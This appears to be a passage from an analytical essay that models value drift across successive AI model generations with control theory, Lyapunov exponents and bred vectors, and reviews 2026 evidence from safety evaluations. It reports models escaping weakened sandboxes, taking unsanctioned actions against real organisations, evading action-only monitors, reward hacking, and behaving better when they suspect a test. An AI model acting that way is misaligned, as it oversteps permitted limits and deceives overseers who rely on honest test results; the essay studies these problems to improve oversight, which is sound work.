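To remove half of a deviation, people need to know roughly how large it is and which way it points. The data-rate theorem in control theory sets a minimum on this knowledge. As *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) summarises it, a controller can keep a quantity that grows by a factor of A per step within bounds if and only if it receives more than log₂(A) bits per step.

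Suppose developers know only that the deviation lies in an interval of width w. With R bits, they can tell which of 2ᴿ equal parts of the interval contains it. They subtract the midpoint of that part, which leaves an uncertainty of width w/2ᴿ, and this grows to m·w/2ᴿ in the next generation. The uncertainty shrinks over time only if 2ᴿ is larger than m, so R must be above log₂(m), which is 0.38 bits per generation for m = 1.3. This is the same threshold as q = 0.23, because a correction based on R bits leaves 1/2ᴿ of the uncertainty, and that fraction corresponds to 1 − q.

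Each accurate yes-or-no answer halves the uncertainty. One answer every two generations would be enough, since the deviation grows 1.69-fold in that time, but one every three generations would be too few, since the deviation would grow 2.2-fold.

Tatikonda and Mitter extended the theorem to several directions, where the required rate is the sum of the logarithms of all the multipliers above 1. Ten unstable directions with a multiplier of 1.3 need 3.8 bits per generation. Nair and Evans showed that the same condition is necessary and sufficient to keep the mean squared deviation bounded when random disturbances can be arbitrarily large. A practical scheme may need more than the minimum rate. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) uses such a stricter condition for systems with unknown disturbances, and notes that designers can bring the rate as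 close to the minimum as they like by tailoring how measurements are encoded to the system.

For nonlinear systems, holding a process at an equilibrium still requires information equal to the sum of the logarithms of the unstable multipliers at that point. But *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that keeping the process within a region, or stabilising it from any starting point, is a fundamentally different problem. The figure of 0.38 bits therefore applies to a lineage that is already close to the saddle.

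Safety tests produce far more than 0.38 bits per generation, so the amount of information is unlikely to be the obstacle, but the information has to concern the right direction. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that each unstable direction needs its own reliable stream of information when the channel is noisy. Even a thousand accurate measurements of sycophancy do not help correct an unrelated trait that no test or training signal measures. That trait's deviation keeps growing at the full multiplier m while every measured trait looks stable.

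Correction also requires precise measurement. A deviation of 0.00013 is far below the detection floor, so a test that finds nothing in every generation provides almost no information about it. To correct deviations that small, developers need a finer signal, such as training that compares many thousands of a model's answers with a written standard. If they acted only on deviations above 0.01, the lineage's deviation would rise above the floor, fall below it after a correction, and rise above it again two or three generations after the last detection. The record would contain regular small failures, and once correction stopped, the next detection would come within about two generations.

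### How much oversight is enough?

So far m and q have stayed constant. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the need for correction will grow. They treat alignment as continuing maintenance, in which the pressure to drift rises with a "measurability gap" between what AI agents can do and what people have the resources to check. A fixed amount of human oversight maintains alignment only up to a frontier. Beyond it, alignment decays unless institutions increase their capacity to steer, by making AI systems easier to observe and improving human overseers' abilities.

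In the simpler correction model, the frontier is the line m(1 − q) = 1. With q fixed at 0.5, correction holds as long as m is below 2. If m rose from 1.3 by 0.02 per generation, the lineage would reach the frontier at generation 35, even though the developers were still removing half of the deviation each generation.

Catalini and colleagues also expect human oversight to weaken without anyone deciding to reduce it. People learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, and AI is taking over those tasks, so fewer future experts will get the practice. Existing experts also turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. These are predictions from an economic model, but they give a reason q could fall while a laboratory's official procedures stay the same.

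### What have the laboratories recorded?

Real lineages are still short. By major version number, Anthropic has reached Claude 5 and OpenAI GPT-6. Counting every release, Anthropic's documents from 2026 discuss at least ten models, from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but these do not form a single line because the Sonnet, Opus and Mythos classes run in parallel. It is also unclear how much each model contributed to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the model, describes part of the training data only as synthetic data generated by other models.

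That card covers harmful requests, political bias, misuse of agents, honesty, cheating on training tasks and the ability to evade monitoring, among other topics. On alignment in general, the cards mostly compare a new model with other recent Claude models. In June 2026, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5, from the end of that month, rated the model's alignment risk as very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models. In September, Mythos 5.1 showed slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than Opus 5, but less than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse, and less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

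The tests find deviations in every model, some larger than before and some smaller, so this is not the long clean record assumed in the previous section. It looks more like the record of a lineage whose developers repair visible faults, and such a record is compatible with natural multipliers above or below 1.

The largest measured change is in how AI agents behave in sandboxes, isolated environments that limit which files and networks the agents can reach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in tests with deliberately weakened sandboxes, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

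*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic runs tests of this kind. An agent gets a routine task that something outside its sandbox would help it finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report by 杨 (2026) for the Chinese outlet DoNews, gives more detail. Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, and the instructions never authorise the agent to use anything outside the sandbox. Siren's strict measure counts only cases where a model used outside resources without reasonable authorisation. That rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. But these newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

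If the models form a lineage, the strict figures suggest a multiplier of about 0.5 from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 and about 0.1 for the next step. Treating either as m would be a mistake. Anthropic has not settled what caused the improvement, but its researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have contributed. That training is part of q. The fall is good evidence that developers can reduce a fault they have found and measured, but very weak evidence about how the fault would change if they stopped correcting it.

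Siren also shows directly how correction can mask a trait. Anthropic tried telling models the sandbox's rules, giving them a tool for reporting security flaws, and checking their commands before they ran. With all these measures in place, the strict rate for Mythos 5 fell from 25.8% to 0.1%. The model was the same in both cases, so someone who saw only the lower figure would know little about the model's own tendencies.

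### Changing tests and late discoveries

A series of test results is easiest to interpret if the tests stay the same, but laboratories have good reasons to change them. Anthropic introduced new and more detailed measurements of test awareness with Mythos 5. Running a new test on older models, as Anthropic did with Siren, makes the results comparable across models. But Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before deployment, partly to decide which behaviours to address. Once developers use a test's results to choose what to fix, later scores on that test measure the fix at least as much as the underlying trait.

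Incidents also lead to changes in testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice for such tests at the time but no longer is. If later models do not repeat this behaviour in AISI's cyber tests, it may be partly because they no longer have the opportunity.

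A record can also look clean because nobody has searched it thoroughly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that wrongly had an internet connection. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic came across that set while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the fourth case. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and dated from January, so it had been missing from the known record for about seven months. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

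These discoveries led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the card for Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still relies partly on the company's record. It gives experience with prior models as one of four reasons to think that severe misalignment across many situations has not gone unnoticed, alongside experiments with adversarial training, the training processes themselves and a direct assessment of the models. The report also lists two relevant limits: a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

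### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in AISI's testing, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, and that unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal a test.

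Rising awareness of being tested could make a constant trait appear to shrink. Suppose three successive generations all misbehave in 20% of cases when they don't suspect a test and never when they do. If they suspect a test in 50%, 80% and 96% of cases respectively, the measured rates of misbehavior are 10%, 4% and 0.8%. An observer would infer multipliers of 0.4 and 0.2 for a trait that did not change.

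However, a model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure that comes closer to the effect on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores whether awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts with a high score was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

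Assuming awareness had no effect on Mythos 5, it could fully explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox results only if it prevented about 92% of the cases in which Mythos 5.2 would otherwise have used outside resources. AISI's figure of 96% is high enough to allow this, but Anthropic's figure of 43% is not, which would suggest that training caused much of the fall. The comparison is rough, because the three figures come from different tests and the readings of internal states may miss some awareness. The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour, and an observer of the series would need that estimate.

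The same dispute has arisen over AISI's incident. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers replayed the scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

Bad behaviour is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it attacked were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators count undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.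 In a series of results, a failure therefore deserves more weight than a success when the model suspects it is being tested.

### What if AI does the correcting?

AI systems already do part of the work of correction, and in experiments by Chen and colleagues their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. AI also speeds up the rest of the research. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, notes that Claude sped up the code for training a small model by a factor of 3 in May 2025 and 52 in April 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

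Faster research could shorten the warning in calendar time. The card for Mythos 5 appeared in June 2026, and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is about two and a half months per version. At this pace, the 15 generations between the end of correction and the first detection would take about three years. If generations came 1.9 times as fast, they would take about 20 months, but people might not be able to check results any faster.

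A more basic change is that correction would become part of the generation map, because its quality would depend on the values of the model that carries it out. Suppose generation n moves its successor a fraction q of the way toward some standard. If the standard is the intended values, the effective multiplier is m(1 − q), exactly as with human correction. But if the model treats its own values as the standard, it pulls its successor from m·y(n) back to y(n), and the multiplier is

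m(1 − q) + q

For m = 1.3 and q = 0.5, this is 1.15. A model that corrects toward itself can slow the growth but cannot reverse it for any q below 1. If this kind of correction replaced human correction, the made-up lineage would typically pass the detection floor after about 27 generations instead of 15.

Catalini and colleagues similarly warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems share blind spots. But even an imperfect corrector can reduce deviations. If 40% of its pull were toward the intended values and 60% toward its own, the multiplier would be 0.95, so deviations would still shrink.

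The best reply to these worries is that nobody has to stop correcting. If correction continues with the same strength, m(1 − q) is the multiplier that matters, and a long record under correction is direct evidence about it. Correction may also improve. People could not have read 481 million transcripts, but automated filters reduced them to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. AI researchers can also write tests for traits that nobody measures today, which would allow correction along new directions. OpenAI already uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, alongside monitoring during training and internal use.

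This reply is persuasive for faults that developers can measure and that the correcting models don't share. It is weaker if models become harder to observe. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than they anticipated. According to an account of their results in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra needed no written reasoning to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. When Mythos 5.2 tried to leave the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which it refused to try, and it refused in 64% of all its test runs. The version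 tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

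## How could a saddle be told from an attractor before the escape?

The most direct test is for developers to copy a generation, change the copy's values slightly, and run both versions through several more generations of the same training. The difference between the two lines eventually disappears near an attractor, but part of it grows near a saddle.

Such a test can also separate the natural multiplier m from q, the fraction of the deviation that people remove. A corrected record shows only their combined effect. Developers could run one disturbed copy with their usual corrections and another without them. If a deviation changes by a factor of 0.65 per generation in the corrected line and 1.3 in the uncorrected one, m is 1.3 and q is 0.5.

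### Random and aimed pushes

Suppose the made-up lineage has 10,000 directions, one with multiplier 1.3 and the rest with multiplier 0.5, and nobody knows which one is unstable. A push of length 0.05 in a random direction is spread over all of them, so its component along the unstable direction is typically 0.05/√10,000, or 0.0005, which is 500 times the lineage's own initial deviation. The tests detect the push through generation 2, then detect nothing until generation 12, when the growing component passes the detection floor of 0.01. Without a push, the lineage's own deviation would take 36 generations to pass that floor.

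A random push is less useful when there are more directions, because each hundredfold increase in their number delays detection by 8.8 generations. With a million directions, detection takes 21 generations, and with a billion it takes 34, which is hardly better than waiting. Transmission noise also reduces the advantage, because the noise itself acts as a push. At noise of 0.0001, an undisturbed lineage becomes detectable after about 17 generations.

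A push that leads to no growth also limits how large the growth multiplier could be. If the push had a component of 0.0005 in the unstable direction, forty generations without detectable growth rule out multipliers above about 1.08. Without the push, a starting component of 0.000001 would leave multipliers up to 1.26 possible.

A push of 0.05 along the unstable direction works much faster. It grows to 0.065 after one generation and 0.11 after three, so developers would see it almost immediately. However, it is difficult to know in advance which direction is unstable.

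Passive monitoring avoids that difficulty but loses the head start. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tracks how far a model's answers drift over up to 20 rounds of self-improvement, and stops a run if the drift exceeds a threshold set from three trial rounds. The made-up lineage's growing deviation would reach only about 0.0002 in 20 generations. The paper is also weak evidence that its tasks settled, since it gives the share that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

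### Bred vectors in weather forecasting

Meteorologists face a similar problem. Their picture of today's weather contains errors in a huge number of directions, and only some of those errors will grow enough to spoil the forecast. Toth and Kalnay (1995), in *Ensemble Forecasting at NMC and the Breeding Method*, describe a way to find the growing ones, which the US National Meteorological Center had used since December 1992:

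1. Add a small, arbitrary disturbance to the current state of the atmosphere.
2. Run the forecast model for a short time, such as a day, from both the disturbed and the undisturbed state.
3. Subtract one forecast from the other.
4. Rescale the difference to the size of the original disturbance.
5. Add it to the next day's state and repeat from step 2.

The rescaled difference is a bred vector. Growing components make up a larger share of it after every round, while shrinking ones disappear.

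In the lineage with 10,000 directions, each round multiplies the growing component by 1.3/0.5, or 2.6, relative to the rest. Before rescaling, the total difference is multiplied by 0.50, 0.50, 0.51, 0.54, 0.71, 1.05, 1.25 and 1.29 in the first eight rounds. The difference grows from round six, and after round eight it points almost entirely along the unstable direction. Developers could then examine what distinguishes the two models and write a test for it. With AI models, developers might take the difference between the weights of two successors, if both start from the same initial weights and see their training data in the same order. Otherwise, ordinary training randomness could dominate the difference.

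In the atmosphere, most of the decaying components disappear within three or four days, and the disturbance then grows about 1.6-fold per day. Toth and Kalnay compared twenty breeding cycles with different starting disturbances and found similar patterns over only about half the globe. Elsewhere, several patterns seemed to grow at similar rates, and which one appeared depended on the details of the cycle. A lineage with several similar multipliers would likewise need several cycles.

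The size of the disturbance also matters. Disturbances between about 1% and 10% of the atmosphere's natural variability grew at similar rates, but those below 0.1% grew more than fivefold per day, because breeding then picked out convection, the rapid rise of warm air. Convective disturbances grow fast but stop growing while still small, so they matter little for a forecast several days ahead. A very small push to a model's values might similarly reveal a quirk of wording that grows quickly, then levels off at a harmless size.

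### Measuring the growth rate

Breeding also provides an estimate of the multiplier. If d(k) is the size of the difference after k generations without rescaling, the average growth over N generations is

λ(N) = (1/N) · [ln(d(1)/d(0)) + ln(d(2)/d(1)) + … + ln(d(N)/d(N−1))]

This is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* (2026) uses to measure how fast nearby trajectories separate. With rescaling, each ratio compares the size of the difference at the end of a round with its size at the start of that round. An exponent of 0.262 corresponds to a multiplier of 1.3, and a negative exponent to a multiplier below 1. The full Lyapunov exponent is the limit as the difference approaches zero and the number of steps approaches infinity.

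Researchers can calculate the finite-time exponent over a moving window. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a tutorial, notes that the spread of the results narrows as the window gets longer. Suppose the logarithm of the growth factor varies randomly by 0.3 from one generation to the next. The average over 4 generations is then uncertain by 0.15, which is barely enough to tell a multiplier of 1.3 from 1. Over 16 generations the uncertainty falls to 0.075, which is enough. Telling 1.05 from 1 with the same confidence would take about 460 generations.

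The window should also leave out the first few rounds. In the breeding example, the average over all eight rounds is −0.31, which would suggest an attractor, but the average over the last two is 0.24.

According to *Stochastically perturbed bred vectors* (2020), Lyapunov vectors, the directions that belong to the exponents, come from infinitely small disturbances in a linearised model, whereas bred vectors come from finite disturbances in the full model. The two agree as the disturbance shrinks. *Stochastically perturbed bred vectors in multi-scale systems* (2018) explains that every bred vector then lines up with the fastest-growing direction, which forecasters dislike because they want a variety of disturbances. In a lineage, breeding would therefore find the fastest-growing flaw and miss a slower one. To find the slower flaw, developers would have to remove the component along the faster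 one after every round.

*Predictability*, a review of ways to characterise complexity, describes another variant, in which one measures how long a difference takes to grow from one size to a somewhat larger one, shrinks the difference again, and repeats. A doubling time of 2.64 generations, for example, gives a rate of ln(2)/2.64, or 0.26. Measuring the rate at several sizes would reveal a flat unstable point. Under the quadratic growth law described earlier, the rate falls from 0.013 per generation at a deviation of 0.05 to 0.0026 at 0.01, whereas close to an ordinary saddle it is the same at both.

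### Seeding a trait

With language models, it is usually easier to push a trait than a direction in the weights, as Roe and colleagues did in their training loops. To measure the multiplier m, researchers could train a copy to show the trait in, say, 1% of its answers, run the loop for several generations, and record the trait's log-odds in each. While the trait is rare, its log-odds change by about ln(m) per generation, so the slope of a line fitted to them estimates ln(m).

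Researchers would also need an unseeded copy for comparison. If 2% of the unseeded copy's answers show the trait, and the seeded line's rate goes from 4% to 3% to 2.5%, the difference between the two halves every generation, although the log-odds of the seeded line's rate fall much more slowly. In that case, the difference is the better measure to follow.

With 2,000 test answers per generation and six generations after the seed, a multiplier of 1.3 gives a slope of 0.26 with a standard error of about 0.03, so it would be easy to detect. A multiplier of 1.05 gives a slope of 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.04, so the result would be inconclusive. Reducing that standard error to half the slope would take about 5,300 answers per generation.

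Collecting more test answers does not remove the randomness of training. If each successor learns from 1,000 answers and the trait appears in 1% of them, about ten answers show the trait, and that number varies by about a third from one generation to the next. A multiplier of 1.3 changes the trait by about the same amount, so researchers would need several seeded lines, trained with different random numbers.

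Seeding the trait at more than one level helps researchers identify the kind of growth. Under ordinary exponential growth, the log-odds rise equally fast from 1% and from 0.1%. Under the softmax rule described earlier, they rise about ten times more slowly from 0.1%, so extrapolating from a multiplier measured at 1% would greatly underestimate how long the trait could stay rare.

Developers could choose which traits to seed by looking for those that already correlate with high reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* ranked a model's internal features by their correlation with reward before training began. The five features with the most positive correlations generally grew, the five with the most negative generally shrank, and five with correlations near zero ended up close to where they started. The initial correlation predicted the direction of the change better than the size of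 the change.

### How many samples does a rare behaviour need?

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of answers, the chance that n independent answers all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. Ruling out a frequency of p with 95% confidence therefore takes about 3/p answers without the behaviour, which is 300 for a frequency of 1% and three million for one in a million.

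In the table, the deviation is the frequency of a behaviour, which starts at 0.000001 and reaches the failure level at 0.1. Taking ten times as many samples lowers the detection floor tenfold. This gives 8.8 more generations of warning if the deviation multiplies by 1.3 each generation, and 47 more if it multiplies by 1.05.

| Answers tested per generation | Detection floor | Warning at m = 1.3 | Warning at m = 1.05 |
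|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.01 | 8 generations | 47 generations |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 17 | 94 |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 26 | 141 |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 35 | 188 |

Showing that a behaviour is growing takes far more samples than finding it. To detect a 30% increase between two consecutive generations, developers would need to see the behaviour about 100 times in the earlier one. If it appears there with probability p per sample, that takes about 100/p samples, more than thirty times as many as finding it. Combining data from several generations reduces the number needed.

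Well-chosen prompts can further reduce the number of answers needed. If a behaviour occurs in one in a million ordinary answers but in one in 1,000 answers to prompts designed to provoke it, 3,000 answers to those prompts are enough to find it. But the result describes the model's behaviour only on those prompts, where the behaviour may grow at a different rate than in ordinary use.

Another method works even if the behaviour never appears. *Trait Hitchhiking* ran the model over answers it had already written and used the probability it assigned to each word to calculate how each training update changed the probability of those answers. Developers could do the same with an answer they wrote themselves, which would let them track an answer with a probability of one in a billion across generations without ever sampling it. But a harmful behaviour can be worded in many ways, and the probability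 of one wording may change only because the model's style does.

### Forecasting reward hacking

Some researchers now forecast growth before a training run begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) study reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Their models solved programming problems in two flawed environments. In one, a model could write its own version of the function that checked its solution, and in the other, it could memorise the answers to a few visible examples. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks.

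For each training problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack, and anything else, without simulating the model's weights. At each simulated step, it draws answers from these probabilities and then adjusts the log-odds of every outcome according to which answers earned reward. These adjustments also account for effects between problems, so a hack on one can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fitted the adjustments to ten real runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then simulated each new training recipe 100 times to obtain a range of onset times.

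They tested the forecasts on eight recipes that the simulator had not seen, using a model with 4 billion parameters and ten real runs per recipe. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual order (1 would be a perfect match). Forecasts from five real runs of the same recipe were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The full dataset covers 325 runs and took about 9,000 GPU hours.

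A model that hacked more often at the start did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. In the environment with visible examples, ordinary wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at first and memorised answers were much rarer, but the memorised answers eventually took over. The order of the problems also affected the onset. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four orderings, and in real runs hacking began 96.6% later with these than with four standard ones. An initial test of hacking would not have shown this difference, because the orderings affected how hacking grew.

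The result is encouraging but limited evidence about lineages. It shows that researchers can measure growth in a small model with little compute and use it to predict growth in a somewhat larger one. But SimHack covers a single training run, with problems from the same set and a kind of hacking that the researchers already knew how to detect. When a behaviour is too rare to appear in the initial samples, SimHack's forecast starts from an assumed small positive probability, because the log-odds of zero are undefined.

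### Growth that dies out

As an earlier example showed, a deviation can grow for a while even at an attractor, so growth over a few generations does not prove that a lineage is near a saddle. The growth can be large, as in the map

(x, y) → (0.5x + 5y, 0.5y)

which multiplies a deviation by the matrix [[0.5, 5], [0, 0.5]]. Both multipliers are 0.5, so every deviation eventually disappears. But a deviation of (0, 1) first goes to (5, 0.5), then (5, 0.25), (3.75, 0.125) and (2.5, 0.06), and only after six generations is it smaller than at the start. Here y might be a judge's slight tolerance of flattery, and x the amount of flattery in the answers. The tolerance halves every generation, but while it lasts it produces a lot of flattery.

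Temporary growth can still be dangerous. In this map, a push of 0.05 in y produces a deviation of 0.25, and the deviation stays above the failure level of 0.1 through generation 4.

Temporary growth differs from growth at a saddle in how the growth factor changes. In this map, where the growth is temporary, the factor goes from 5 to 1, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.63, and keeps falling toward 0.5. In the breeding example, which has a saddle, it rose from 0.5 toward 1.3. The average log growth factor since the push can have the wrong sign in either case. It stays positive for five generations in this map, and negative for 17 after the random push near the saddle.

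Toth and Kalnay draw the same distinction. Breeding finds the fastest growth that can last, whereas the European weather centre ECMWF calculated the disturbances that would grow most over 36 hours. Such a disturbance can briefly outgrow the leading Lyapunov vector while it turns toward that vector's direction, but this can happen only once. They thought random errors were unlikely to point in these directions, and the same should hold for random pushes to a lineage with thousands of directions. Aimed pushes are riskier, because developers who search for whatever grows most in one generation are selecting for this temporary growth, which can be mistaken for a sign of a saddle.

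Averaging can also show growth when a typical lineage doesn't grow. Suppose a trait is equally likely to double or halve each generation. A typical lineage ends up about where it started. But the average growth factor is 1.25 per generation, so after ten generations the average over many lineages is about nine times the starting value, because a few lineages double much more often than they halve. Toth and Kalnay discuss this effect in weather models. Averaging the logarithms instead removes it.

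A large push can cause a different kind of false alarm by carrying the lineage out of the attractor's basin. Under the earlier made-up rule, for example, self-interest pushed from 0 to 0.5 would keep growing, even though 0 is stable.

### What could such tests miss?

Seeding only tests traits that somebody thought of, and the ways traits pass between models are not always visible. Engels and Nanda removed date confusion and blackmail from the student model by having a different teacher model answer small sets of prompts. Leaving those prompts out did not remove the traits. A trait planted with obvious examples may therefore spread differently from one that arises by itself.

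Some methods can suggest candidates. In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda present a method that can identify a trait planted in a teacher's data without a prior description of the trait. They tested it on datasets with both a poisoned and a clean version, which developers of a real lineage would not have. The research institute Ai2 reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, used Ai2's open training data to predict how a model's behaviour would change and to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples.

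Tests on small models could also mislead, because a small error in the multiplier can reverse the conclusion. If the multiplier is 1.05 in a large model and 0.95 in the small model used to study it, the small model will be stable even though the large one is not. Training affected reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3, but vigji did not find this effect in the open model Olmo 3, which shows that such differences between models are possible.

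Testing full-sized models would avoid this problem but would be slow. At two and a half months per generation, a test with a random push, which takes 12 generations, would last two and a half years, and by then the developers would probably have changed their training methods. Shorter loops are faster, but they leave out parts of the generation map, such as the research that one model does on the next.

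Models' ability to recognise tests could also hide growth. OpenAI says such recognition has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. If it hides the same share of cases in every generation, the slope for a rare behaviour hardly changes. But if it hides 50% of cases at first and 90% six generations later, a behaviour that grows by a factor of 1.3 per generation becomes 4.8 times as common while its measured rate falls slightly.
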